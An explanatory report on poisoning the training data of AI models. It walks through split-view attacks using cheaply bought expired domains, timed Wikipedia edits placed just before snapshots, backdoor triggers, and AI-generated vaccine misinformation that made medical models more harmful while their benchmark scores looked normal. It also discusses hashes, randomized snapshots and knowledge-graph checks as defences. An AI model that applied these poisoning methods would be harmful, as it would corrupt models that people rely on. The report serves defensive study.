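# Low-cost attacks on AI trained on open web data, and who can mount them

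## How public web text becomes training data, and what an attacker needs

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word (a "token"). It learns to do this in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from a huge collection of text that developers draw mostly from the public web. In the later stages, called post-training, developers use much smaller and more carefully chosen material to turn the model into an assistant, or into an agent that can take actions such as running commands.

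Anyone can publish on the web, so people the developer doesn't know write most of what a model learns from. Data poisoning means placing content in training data to change the resulting model's behaviour. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US standards institute's catalogue of attacks on AI (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), traces the first cases to 2006 and 2008, when the targets were systems that learned to recognise computer worms and spam. Language models learn from a collection of text that is far more open to attackers. Since 2023 researchers have shown that parts of such an attack can cost tens of dollars or take only a few hundred documents, which raises the question of who could carry out a whole attack.

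### From a web page to a model

When a hobbyist publishes a guide to adjusting bicycle brakes, the hobbyist and the hosting company control the page, but other people can add text to it too. Readers can post in the comment section, and on a wiki, strangers can rewrite the guide itself. If the hobbyist forgets to renew the site's domain name, whoever buys it next can publish anything there.

A web page is first collected by a crawl, an automated collection of web pages. Many training sets use the crawl published by Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, which cites a 2024 Mozilla Foundation report that found filtered versions of Common Crawl's data in 64% of the 47 language models examined. The crawler finds addresses through public links and the lists of pages that sites publish for search engines. In a mailing-list exchange, Hugo and Nagel's *Mixture of questions* (2023), Common Crawl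 engineer Sebastian Nagel explained that a site's position in the web's network of links determines how many of its pages the crawler samples, so a well-linked cycling site gets more pages in than an isolated one.

Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.10 billion pages from 40.8 million hosts, including 479 million addresses that no earlier crawl had visited. According to Common Crawl's (2026) post on measuring its coverage, the crawler returns less and less often to pages that do not change. A new comment under an old article may therefore go uncollected for a long time. Site owners can keep the crawler out with a short instruction in robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers what they may fetch, according to Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Otherwise, the crawler's operator decides what to collect. The large AI companies also run their own crawlers,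 and outsiders know much less about what those collect.

The crawler stores the page's code, so the developer next runs a program that extracts the readable text and removes menus, footers and advertisements. Common Crawl saves a page as the server sends it, before any scripts run, so the copy lacks anything a browser would load afterwards. The brake article will usually be kept, but the comments will be kept only if the server sends them with the page and the extraction program classifies them as readable text.

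After extraction, developers filter and deduplicate the crawled text, which further narrows what enters a training set. Most companies keep these steps private, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each one for a model built by the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute. The institute began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl archives. Simple rules removed pages that came from blocklisted addresses, were too short or too long, were full of symbols or repetition, or were not in English, which left 38.8 billion. Removing exact copies reduced the number to 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies reduced it to 9.8 billion. A further pass cut long passages that recurred across the collection and left 9.7 billion.

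A classifier, a small program trained to sort text, then scored each remaining document for quality, and the team sampled high-scoring documents more heavily than low-scoring ones. In their example, they drop the lowest-scoring 40% of documents and include each of the top 5% seven times. The final mix held 3.15 billion web documents, which made up about three quarters of its tokens.

The starting figure of 252.6 counts a page once for every crawl that captured it, so the ratio of 3.15 to 252.6, about 1%, is not a page's chance of getting in. It is also hard to say how many poisoned documents an attack involves, because the number posted can differ from the number used in training. An attacker who posts 250 identical texts may have one left after deduplication, while a single text with a high quality score may be repeated several times during training.

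Other developers arrange the steps differently. *CuraWeb* (2026) first removes exact copies, reducing 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion, and then applies its blocklist. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) blocks addresses already known to be malicious and adds a classifier for sensitive content. But the usual filters screen for bad writing rather than attacks. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) points out that they evaluate each document as a whole and were not designed to detect one hostile passage in an otherwise decent page. The developer controls all these steps, and outsiders cannot modify them.

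The selected text is then used for pretraining, which adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in small steps so that it predicts the text better. Olmo 3 then went through a shorter stage, called midtraining, on about 100 billion tokens of higher-quality material. More than a fifth of those tokens came from high-scoring Common Crawl pages, so a good article on brakes could be used in both stages.

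In post-training, Olmo 3 learned from example conversations, from pairs of better and worse answers, and from reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for answers that pass a check. The developer selects this material, and much of it comes from other AI models. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) treats these later stages as closed to ordinary web users. That is broadly right, but *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers often buy fine-tuning examples from outside contractors, and an attacker might become one. Researchers have studied the practicality of that route much less.

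An attacker who plants text for training may wait many months to learn whether it had any effect. For example, Olmo 3's crawled web pages stop at the end of December 2024, and its developers published their report on the model a year later.

### Poison, backdoors and the size of the dose

Some attackers poison training data to give a model a general bias, such as favouring one brand of car whenever cars come up. Others plant a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a particular trigger. The trigger can be a word, a string of characters or a situation. Without it the model behaves normally, so a developer who does not know the trigger can run the usual tests and see nothing wrong.

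The dose can be measured by the poison count, which is the number of poisoned documents in the training data, or by the poison rate, which is their share of all training data. The same count can give very different rates, depending on the size of the training set. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them come to 420,000 tokens. The table compares that amount with three training sets and shows how many such documents an attacker would need if success depended on reaching a rate of 0.1%.

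| Training set | Size in tokens | 250 documents as a share | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600-million-parameter model (Souly and colleagues) | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,000 |
| 13-billion-parameter model (Souly and colleagues) | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |
| Olmo 3 pretraining mix | 5.93 trillion | 0.000007% | about 3.5 million |

Larger models are safer from poisoning if success depends on the rate of poisoned documents, because the attacker has to write more of them to maintain that rate. Size gives no such protection if success depends on the count. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough for one simple backdoor at both sizes in the first two rows. The last row is only a calculation, since they did not train a model at that scale.

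### Who the attacker is

Security researchers try to define a threat model before they call an attack easy or hard. A threat model states explicitly who the attacker is and what they want, know, can access and can afford.

An attacker's goal might be to spread a claim, make a model useless on some topic, get past its safety training, or have an agent run a harmful command. Their knowledge of the data and the model can range from complete ("white-box", in Vassilev and colleagues' terms) to almost none ("black-box"). Their access is what they can write to, which might be their own website, other people's comment sections, a contractor's work queue, or the training set itself. Their budget includes time and skill as well as money.

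Two papers on the same kind of attack can make very different assumptions about the attacker's access. Souly and colleagues assume an attacker who can already alter a fixed number of training examples at will, which suits their purpose of finding out how many an attack needs. Graf and colleagues assume an attacker who uses the web as any reader or site owner does, cannot see or directly change the training data, and does not know which pages the crawler will take. Souly and colleagues' results do not apply to the second attacker until someone shows how that attacker could get the examples into the training data.

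That person roughly fits the definition of a "low-resource actor", which is a person or small group with little money, no insider access and no means of training large models. The lack of computing power matters because such an actor cannot test an attack on a full-sized model. They can try it on a small one and hope that the result carries over. Ettinger and colleagues put the price of training their largest Olmo 3 model at about 2.75 million dollars, for 56 days on 1,024 specialised chips.

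An insider may have just as little money, but works for the developer or one of its suppliers and can directly access post-training data or the filters. A company has a budget and staff who know how to get pages noticed, but it risks its reputation and legal position. A state can pay for years of work, run whole networks of sites, and try to recruit an insider. An attack that is cheap for any of these three may still be out of reach for two people with a laptop.

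### Six hurdles

An attack through training data has to clear six hurdles, and a study may test only one or two of them.

1. Making the content. Someone has to write the poisoned text, or generate it with a language model. This is usually the cheapest part.
2. Placing it. The text has to appear where a crawler might find it, on the attacker's own site or on someone else's. Site owners and moderators stand in the way.
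3. Getting it through the crawl and the filters. The crawler must take the page, extraction must keep the passage, and curation must not throw it out. The attacker controls none of this directly.
4. Having an effect on the model. The usual measure for a backdoor is the attack success rate, the share of test prompts on which the planted behaviour appears.
5. Lasting through post-training. The developer goes on training the model on clean examples, some of them meant to remove bad behaviour, and the planted behaviour may fade.
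6. Being activated in use. A slanted opinion needs only a user who asks about the subject. A backdoor needs its trigger, and Vassilev and colleagues note that the attacker must therefore have a hand in the model's input as well as in its training data. An attacker can type the trigger, but then the behaviour appears in the attacker's own session. To reach other people, the trigger has to be something they would type anyway, or has to sit in a document that the model reads for them.

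Headlines about cheap attacks mostly quote the price of clearing one hurdle. The 60 dollars that could have bought a set of expired web addresses would have paid only for placing content. The figure of 250 documents applies to the fourth hurdle, after an attacker has cleared the first three. Anthropic, the AI company that took part in that work, wrote in October 2025 that an attacker's main difficulty had always been getting any chosen text into the training set, not the exact number of examples.

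Graf and colleagues define the inclusion probability as the chance that one attempt to place content on the web ends with that content in the final training set. They calculate it by multiplying the chances that a page accepts the text, that the crawl and extraction capture it, and that the filters let it pass. If the inclusion probability is *p*, an attacker who wants *n* poisoned documents in the set should expect to make *n*/*p* attempts. Suppose, with invented figures, that each attempt costs one cent and the attacker wants 250 documents. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, the attacker should expect to make 250,000 attempts and spend $2,500. If one in a hundred thousand succeeds, that rises to 25 million attempts and $250,000, and many site owners would probably notice. In either case, the money is wasted if post-training removes the behaviour or nobody ever supplies the trigger.

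An attacker with little money could still succeed despite these hurdles. Some goals involve fewer or lower hurdles, and an attacker who doesn't mind failing can try many times. But the total cost depends on the hardest hurdle, so we can't learn it from a study that measured a different one.

### Training data and retrieval

Many AI products also read the web when someone asks a question. In retrieval, the system fetches pages and gives them to the model along with the question, so the model can use pages it was never trained on. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish the two routes by whether the attacker controls the training data or the documents a system takes in while it runs.

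Someone who plants a page for retrieval still has to write and publish it, but the later obstacles differ from those in poisoning training data. A search index has to include the page, the page has to rank high enough for the system to select it, and the model has to rely on it in the answer. The page does not have to get past training filters, deduplication or post-training on clean examples, although post-training may have made the model less likely to accept what it reads. The effect can begin soon after the page is indexed, and it generally ends when the page disappears or the system stops selecting it. Poison in a model's parameters remains after the attacker deletes the original page, and the developer may have to retrain the model to remove it.

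An attacker can also combine the routes. Anthropic gives the example of an attacker who plants a backdoor during training and puts its trigger on a website, so that the model breaks down when it retrieves the page.

Training and retrieval are easy to confuse in the news. A chatbot that repeats a false claim from an obscure site may only be repeating a page it just found through web search, though people often say that someone has poisoned the model. A first check is to ask the same question with web search switched off. If the claim disappears, retrieval is the likelier explanation. If it stays, it probably came from training, though that alone does not show that anyone planted it there.

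## Buying expired domains and timing Wikipedia edits

Most earlier research on data poisoning assumed that the attacker could already change the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues asked how an outsider could do that and what it would cost. The 60-dollar price comes from this paper. The team, mostly from Google and the Swiss university ETH Zurich, posted it in February 2023 and published the final version at a security conference in 2024.

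"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" describes two methods open to an attacker with few resources and little skill, who knows only what the makers of a dataset publish about it. Official security guidance has since adopted the paper's names for both. Split-view poisoning works on datasets that consist of web addresses. Frontrunning poisoning works on datasets copied from an editable site, such as Wikipedia, at a predictable time.

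### Datasets that are lists of addresses

LAION-5B, published by the non-profit LAION, pairs about five billion images with captions. According to *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), the companies behind the image generators Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Imagen have all disclosed training on parts of it. LAION distributes only the captions and the web addresses of the images, because the images would fill several hundred terabytes and copying them would raise copyright and privacy problems. Each user downloads the images from the original sites.

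Suppose that in 2021 a dataset maker's program finds a photograph on a hobbyist's bicycle site and adds its address and caption to the dataset. A year later the domain name lapses, and someone else buys it and puts a different picture at the same address. Everyone who downloads the dataset from then on gets the new picture with the old caption, while the dataset's makers and earlier users still have the original. The buyer only has to keep renewing the domain and doesn't need to know when anyone will download the dataset.

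The buyer cannot change the captions or add addresses to the list, but the new picture does not go through some of the checks that the original had to pass. When LAION compiled the list for LAION-400M, its dataset of 400 million images, it discarded images that a model judged a poor match for their captions. Unless downloaders repeat that check, or compare each file with a record of the original, they will accept whatever the buyer provides.

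### What 60 dollars buys

Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets to find out how much of each was for sale. They ran the lookups from two data centres, in May and again in August 2022. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed, and as buyable if a registrar, a company that rents out domain names, was offering it. They left out names held by speculators, then ranked the buyable domains by images per dollar and added them up, starting with the highest.

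At July 2023 prices, less than 60 dollars a year would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or of COYO-700M, a similar list from the company Kakao Brain. That is about 41,000 images in LAION-400M or 75,000 in COYO-700M, at well under a cent each. "Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" gives this price for all ten datasets in one place, but a chart caption describes the cost as only "often" this low. The price is therefore best supported for LAION-400M and COYO-700M, which the abstract names.

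More money buys proportionally less, because buyers start with the domains that offer the most images per dollar. In LAION-400M, $1,000 would have bought control of about 0.05% of the images. In the 2023 version of the paper, which used prices from a year earlier, Carlini and colleagues put the share for $10,000 at about 0.06%.

The table lists the ten datasets. The first three are parts of LAION-5B, and the last three are collections of faces, mostly of celebrities. The figures in the last two columns are minimums.

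| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Downloads a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | 0.02% | 4 |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | 0.02% | 2 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% | 33 |
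| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% | 3 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 7 |
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 15 |

Older lists have more expired domains, but new lists are vulnerable too. On 30 August 2022, the day COYO-700M was released, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that an attacker could have bought for less than $1,000. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting addresses, and some of the domains had expired in the meantime.

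### Downloads, effects and earlier abuse

Buying an expired domain works only if people are still downloading the dataset. To measure how many were, the team bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests they received, about 15 million a month. Some came from web crawlers and other internet users, so the team counted a download only if a single IP address requested at least 90% of a dataset's files on the six domains, including some from each domain, and if at least half of the address's requests were for that dataset. By this strict test, the team could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months.

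The researchers did not poison any of the data. Their server answered every image request with a "not found" message, which makes downloading programs skip the file. A notice on each domain's home page explained the study and offered to return the domain to its former owner. In his 2023 talk *Practical poisoning of machine learning models*, Carlini called the attack "trivial" and said the purchases had given the team control of 0.01% of each dataset.

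The team tested the effect on a model by swapping images in their own copy of LAION-400M and training a CLIP model, which learns to match pictures with text. For each of ten target pictures, they found 1,000 images on buyable domains whose captions contained an unrelated word, such as "apple", and replaced them all with the target, so that the model would learn to call it an apple. Each set of 1,000 was about 0.00025% of the dataset. The attack worked for 60% of the targets. In a second test, they used captions that LAION had marked as unsafe, and made Stable Diffusion's safety filter reject about 90% of ten harmless pictures.

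This is good evidence that an attacker doesn't have to control the captions. But it comes from a single training run, since training such a model again is expensive, and each attack changed how the model treats one particular picture. The domains for each test would have cost up to 1,000 dollars. Sixty dollars buys more than enough images, but perhaps not ones with the right captions.

Criminals have long bought expired domains for other purposes, such as spreading malware, and buying them to poison a dataset had been cheap and possible for years. Carlini and colleagues therefore looked for signs that someone had already done it, searching for domains whose owner and images had both changed. In CC-3M, they found one such domain among those hosting more than ten images, and it belonged to a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement. LAION-400M was harder to check because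 its makers had not kept the original files, and about 183 million of its images had changed in some way by August 2022. The team looked at a few thousand of the domains involved, including the 700 with the most changed images, and found nothing malicious. However, they checked only two of the ten datasets and could have missed a small or carefully disguised change.

### Editing Wikipedia just before the snapshot

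The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, publishes a full copy of the site, called a snapshot, at regular intervals. Developers who train on Wikipedia usually use these snapshots. Wikipedia forbids crawlers from copying the live site.

Anyone can edit a Wikipedia article, but volunteers undo vandalism quickly. Half of the reversals that Carlini and colleagues studied came within five minutes, so a bad edit made at a random time would probably disappear before the next snapshot. But an edit made just before the snapshot program reaches the article stays in that snapshot permanently, even if a volunteer removes it from the live page minutes later.

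In 2022, the timing of Wikipedia snapshots was easy to predict. Wikimedia copied the English Wikipedia on the 1st and 20th of each month and published its progress live. Its programs took nearly a day to go through the articles, in a fixed order and at a steady pace. The researchers could use earlier snapshots to predict when a program would reach a given article, usually to within about 30 minutes. They could not observe the true times exactly, which added roughly another half hour of uncertainty.

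"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" uses 18 months of edit history to estimate how long bad edits survive on Wikipedia. It searches for comments announcing a reversal and assumes that each reversal undid the edit just before it. About 32% of the reversals came more than an hour after the edit.

A timed edit fails if it comes after the snapshot program has copied the article, or so early that someone reverts it first. The researchers scored each article as zero if the edit might have come too late, and otherwise as 1 − *r*, where *r* is the probability that someone reverted the edit before the program arrived. Because they didn't know exactly when the program arrived, they used the earliest possible time to decide whether an edit was late and the latest possible time to calculate *r*. The average score over all articles, with the best choice of timing, was 6.5%.

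Later papers tend to quote this as the share of Wikipedia that an attacker could rewrite. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), for example, describes 6.5% of English Wikipedia as "modifiable". To reach that figure, an attacker would have to make a timed edit to every article without hitting an edit limit or being banned. Carlini and colleagues expected such measures to keep a real attacker below 6.5%, and they acknowledge that they chose the best timing with hindsight. Their other assumptions lower the estimate, because they count doubtful cases as failures and allow only one attempt per article.

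For a small group, the estimate is more useful as a success rate of about one in fifteen per edit. At that rate, getting 250 altered articles into a snapshot would take roughly 3,850 well-timed edits, and Wikipedia's volunteers would probably notice long before the group finished. Changing one particular article is much more realistic, because the attacker can try again. In the 2023 version, Carlini and colleagues give the example of a user asking a database which politicians were gang members, where a false edit would add someone to the answer. Some databases draw on Wikipedia snapshots and update rarely, so the error could last for months.

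Smaller Wikipedias are often easier targets. Of the 35 other languages the team examined, 22 had a higher estimate than English. The median was 8.2% and the highest 25.3%. Snapshots of a small Wikipedia finish sooner, which makes their timing easier to predict, and developers of models for those languages tend to rely on Wikipedia more. The estimates are rough because the team identified reversals from lists of words and none of its members actively contributed to any Wikipedia.

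The team made no edits for this study, so they had to infer survival times from old records. They also did not train a model on an altered snapshot, so the Wikipedia half of the paper covers placing content but not its effects. They told researchers at Wikimedia about the weakness before publishing, and Wikimedia acknowledged it.

### Checking files and delaying snapshots

The makers of a list can counter split-view poisoning simply by publishing a cryptographic hash of each image beside its address. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes. The downloading program computes the hash of each file it receives and discards files that do not match. A buyer of expired domains then gains nothing, provided that the makers computed the hashes from the original images.

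Requiring every image to match its original exactly would make the dataset much smaller, because websites often alter images for innocent reasons. Of CC-3M's 3.3 million original images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly. The other 1.8 million had changed, often because the site had resized or re-encoded them. A strict check would discard them all, though most are probably harmless. In FaceScrub, Carlini and colleagues found that a face-recognition program could still identify the person in 88% of the altered pictures. A looser kind of fingerprint ignores small changes, but a skilled attacker can craft a harmful picture that still matches it.

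The reviewers for the 2024 conference criticized the paper because the remedy is simple. They wrote that the attack works only where standard protection is missing, so it reveals no fundamental flaw. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked this protection, and that three new ones had appeared without it even after they posted their paper. Both points are fair. The weakness is ordinary and has a known fix, but it is likely to persist because the fix means losing more data than most people are willing to give up.

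A maintainer can publish hashes of a dataset's images for years without protecting most of the people who download them. The team contacted the maintainers of all ten datasets, and six now publish hashes of the image files: CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. PubFig and FaceScrub already had hashes, but most of the programs people used to download those datasets ignored them. The team also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests to the team's domains. According to the program's documentation page, PyPI's *img2dataset*, the option is off by default, is suggested for users who want to be "extra safe", and will discard some good images.

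*DataComp* (2023) introduced CommonPool, a list of 12.8 billion images with a hash for each, which it describes as a safeguard against data poisoning. LAION withdrew LAION-5B and LAION-400M in December 2023 because Stanford researchers had found links to suspected child sexual abuse images (404 Media, *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*). LAION (2024) then released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B. It is still a list of links, so its users download images from sites that LAION does not control.

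Carlini and colleagues proposed two changes for Wikipedia. Wikimedia could copy the articles in random order over 24 hours, so that nobody could predict when a given article would be copied. They estimate that a bad edit lasts 2.5 hours on average, about a tenth of a day, and calculate that random order would therefore protect 89.5% of articles. That figure assumes the attacker does not use extra accounts to restore the edit. Wikimedia could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply any reversals that trusted editors made in that time. Editors would catch about 90% of bad edits within a day, compared with 50% within five minutes. Neither change would help much with an article that few people watch, or with an edit so subtle that volunteers accept it.

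Wikimedia has since rebuilt its snapshot system, apparently for other reasons. Wikimedia's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* (2025) gives the aim as guaranteed levels of service. In January 2026, engineers decided to stop the mid-month snapshots and publish only once a month, according to Wikimedia (2026). This halves the opportunities for an attack but leaves the date just as easy to guess. The new files also carry hashes, according to Wikimedia's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (2025). These let a user confirm that a file arrived intact, but they would still match if the file contained a vandalised article. None of these notes mentions random order or a holding period.

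The 6.5% estimate depends on how the old programs worked through the articles, so it may not apply to the new system, which builds its files from an internal data store. But the old system still produces the file containing the current text of all articles, and Wikimedia has no plan to drop it.

### What this means for language models

Carlini and colleagues could guarantee that the poison would reach the dataset because they chose targets with a published list or a published schedule. Most of the text in a language model's training data has neither. Common Crawl's archives contain the pages themselves, so someone who buys a domain after a crawl cannot alter what that crawl collected.

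The buyer can still wait for the next crawl. In an appendix to the 2023 version, Carlini and colleagues argue that the crawler will return to an expired domain it has visited before, collect whatever the new owner has put there, and follow links to further pages. No moderator reviews those pages, and searching ten years of Common Crawl's records for suitable domains cost the team 84 cents. They did not try the attack, and their data suggest it would be unreliable, since one domain received more than 90% of the crawler's visits to the domains they owned. However, they answered the crawler's requests with "not found", which may have discouraged it from coming back.

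A page that the crawler collects must still pass the filters, so the attacker no longer has the certainty that a fixed list gave. But filtering can also help the attacker, because text that passes makes up a larger share of what remains. One megabyte of text was about 0.00000025% of a Common Crawl archive in 2022. If it passed the filtering for CC-100, a multilingual training set built from Common Crawl, it would make up 0.0012% of the English portion and 9.1% of the portion in Oromo, a language of Ethiopia and Kenya.

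Wikipedia's snapshots do follow a schedule, but Wikipedia is a small part of a modern training set. It supplied more than 75% of the words used to train BERT, a language model from 2018. Graf and colleagues estimate that it makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the collection used to train Olmo 3, so they turned to comments on ordinary websites instead. Even if an attacker managed to alter the full 6.5% of Wikipedia articles, those articles would be about 0.004% of the documents in Dolma 3.

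That share understates Wikipedia's importance in two ways. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* points out that developers often repeat Wikipedia articles during training because they consider them reliable. The number of poisoned documents may also matter more than their share, as Souly and colleagues found for one simple backdoor. If so, poisoning a few hundred of Wikipedia's millions of articles could be enough.

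An editor whose changes survive review doesn't need to time them. *Small edits, large models* (2026) traces how language models are influenced by the edits of a volunteer group, the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, who add factual material about animal welfare that complies with Wikipedia's rules. Their edits remain in every later snapshot. They are not an attack, but a patient attacker could use the same method by writing material that other editors would leave alone. Defenses against timed edits, such as random snapshot order or a day's delay, would not stop this.

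## Two thousand generated articles of medical misinformation

After Carlini and colleagues put a price on placing content, a team at New York University put one on writing it. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, Alber, Yang and colleagues used AI to generate 2,000 false articles about vaccines for five dollars. They found that a model trained on data containing these articles produced more harmful medical text than a model trained on the clean version.

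The articles were meant to make a model wrong about a whole subject. They contained no trigger, so anyone who later asks the model about vaccines might get a bad answer.

### Where a model's medical text comes from

The team worked with the Pile, an 800-gigabyte training set from 2020. It consists of named parts, so researchers can see where each piece of text came from. Some parts are hard for an outsider to alter, such as the papers from PubMed, a US government index of biomedical research. Others are ordinary web pages.

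Alber and colleagues searched the Pile for mentions of 60 medical topics. They found well over 200,000 mentions per topic on average, according to Kowatek's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, a repost of an Ars Technica report. The search's main result was that about 27.4% of the medical concepts came from unmoderated web sources, according to Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025) in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*.

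That measures how much a developer relies on unchecked text, but an attacker could alter far less. The Pile is finished, so outsiders can no longer add to it. A newer training set such as Olmo 3's, which is mostly web text, may rely even more on unchecked pages.

### How small a dose still did harm

Half a percent of the 200,000 mentions per topic is 1,000, or 60,000 for all 60 topics. Because poisoning that many would take a lot of text, the researchers tried vaccines alone and kept lowering the share of misinformation to see where the effect would stop. It persisted at every level they tried. Kowatek reports that more than 10% of answers contained wrong information when misinformation made up 0.01% of the training data, and that more than 7% were harmful at 0.001%.

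Clinicians judged the harm by reading passages the models had generated. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) describes this review as blinded, meaning the clinicians did not know which model had produced a passage.

In *Poison the AI Well*, an article on the news site Futurism, Tangermann quotes the paper as reporting a 4.8% increase in harmful content at the smallest dose. That increase is measured against an unpoisoned model, while the 7% is the share of all answers that were harmful, probably including some that would have been harmful anyway. It is also unclear from the quoted sentence whether 4.8% means percentage points or a relative rise. Artsi and colleagues add that the prompts were adversarial, so ordinary questions from patients might produce fewer harmful answers.

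Roughly nine answers in ten were still harmless at 0.001%, so Tangermann's headline that "the Whole Thing Becomes Compromised" at that level is too strong. But a rise of a few percent in harmful answers would matter in a model that millions of people consult about their health.

### What the five dollars paid for

The 2,000 articles totaled one million tokens in a training run of 100 billion. They averaged about 500 tokens, or three quarters of a page, and cost a quarter of a cent each to generate.

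The paper also estimates that a similar attack on Meta's 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 would take 40,000 articles and cost under 100 dollars. LLaMA 2's training set had 2 trillion tokens, twenty times as many as in the experiment, so keeping the poisoning rate at 0.001% takes twenty times as many articles. By the same arithmetic, Olmo 3's 5.93 trillion tokens would require about 119,000 articles and 300 dollars. If the number of poisoned documents matters more than the rate, as Souly and colleagues found for a simple backdoor, the attacker might need far fewer. The researchers simulated the attack on the Pile and altered neither GPT-4 nor LLaMA 2, although NYU Langone, their own institution, writes of injecting misinformation into both models.

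Before language models, labour would have been the main expense. A person writing one such article every half hour would need 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work, to produce two thousand. According to Tangermann, the team generated 150,000 articles within 24 hours. At half an hour each, those would take one person more than 35 years of full-time work.

Deduplication removes copies, which limits the old method of pasting one text thousands of times. A language model can word every article differently at almost no extra cost, and can make the articles convincing. *Generative AI and health misinformation*, a 2026 review, describes models that repeat a false health claim and add a causal explanation for it in scientific-sounding language.

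Safety training does not consistently make models refuse to write medical misinformation, as it is meant to. NYU Langone reports that the team got around these guardrails. *When helpfulness backfires* (2025) found that models do not reliably refuse illogical medical requests, even when they have the knowledge to recognize the error.

### What the price leaves out

According to the paper, an attacker only has to "host harmful information online". The researchers hosted nothing and put the articles straight into their own copy of the data. Five dollars therefore covers the first of the six hurdles, and the experiment skips the second and third to test the fourth, the effect on the model.

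An attacker on the real web would first need somewhere to publish the articles. A single new site could hold all 2,000 cheaply, but a crawler takes few pages from a site that hardly anyone links to. Spreading the articles over 100 sites at, say, ten dollars a year each would cost $1,000 a year, two hundred times what it cost to generate them. Getting other sites to link to those 100 would take more money or time.

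Not every article would make it into the training data. At the invented success rate of one in a thousand used earlier, the attacker would have to write and host two million articles to get 2,000 in. Writing them would cost $5,000, which a small group might still afford, but hosting two million pages of vaccine misinformation unnoticed would be much harder.

The articles might get past the filters fairly well, because fluent medical prose looks like the text a developer wants. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) point out in *Layer of Truth* that the usual filters were not designed to catch a plausible sentence that contradicts an established fact.

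NYU Langone also describes hiding an article in a page's code, where visitors would not see it. The team's example was a fabricated study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia. A crawler that fetched the page would also collect the hidden text, but the extraction program might discard it.

### Why the medical benchmarks looked normal

The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on the benchmarks that developers routinely use for medical models. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with known answers, often multiple-choice, and medical benchmarks cover the whole field. If one had 1,000 questions, 20 of them about vaccines, and the poison made the model get two more of those wrong, its score would fall by 0.2 percentage points, too little for anyone to notice.

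The multiple-choice format also hides damage, because a model that picks the right option from a short list can still add an unprompted false warning when it writes a paragraph of advice. The clinicians read free text, so they could see this kind of harm.

Later studies found that benchmarks also missed poisoning at other stages of training. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about the same on three medical benchmarks after fine-tuning on poisoned medical data. *PoisonForge* (2026) tested 12 open models with 1% of their fine-tuning examples poisoned, and standard benchmark scores fell by at most one point. Heavier poisoning does sometimes lower benchmark scores. Churina and colleagues found that it worsened commonsense reasoning but barely changed scores on alignment tests.

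### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

Alber and colleagues proposed checking a model's output, regardless of its training data. Their check uses a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of medical concepts and the relationships between them, such as which drug treats which disease. A program compares the relationships in a model's answer with those in the graph and flags any it cannot match. The program follows fixed rules, so a person can see why it flagged something. NYU Langone says the method works with any language model, in near-real time, on consumer-grade hardware.

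In the team's tests it caught 91.9% of the harmful content, with an F1 score of 85.7%. F1 combines recall, the share of harmful passages that the check catches, with precision, the share of flagged passages that really are harmful:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With recall at 91.9%, an F1 of 85.7% implies a precision of about 80%, so roughly one alarm in five was false.

False alarms would be much more common in everyday use, where most answers are sound. If half of the test passages were harmful, a precision of 80% would mean that the check wrongly flagged about 23% of the harmless ones. At that rate, if only one everyday answer in a hundred were harmful, 10,000 answers would produce about 92 correct alarms and nearly 2,300 false ones. The real proportions may differ, but a hospital would need to know them before relying on the check. A graph also has to be kept up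 to date, or the program will flag new findings that are correct. The program also cannot easily detect advice that misleads by leaving something out.

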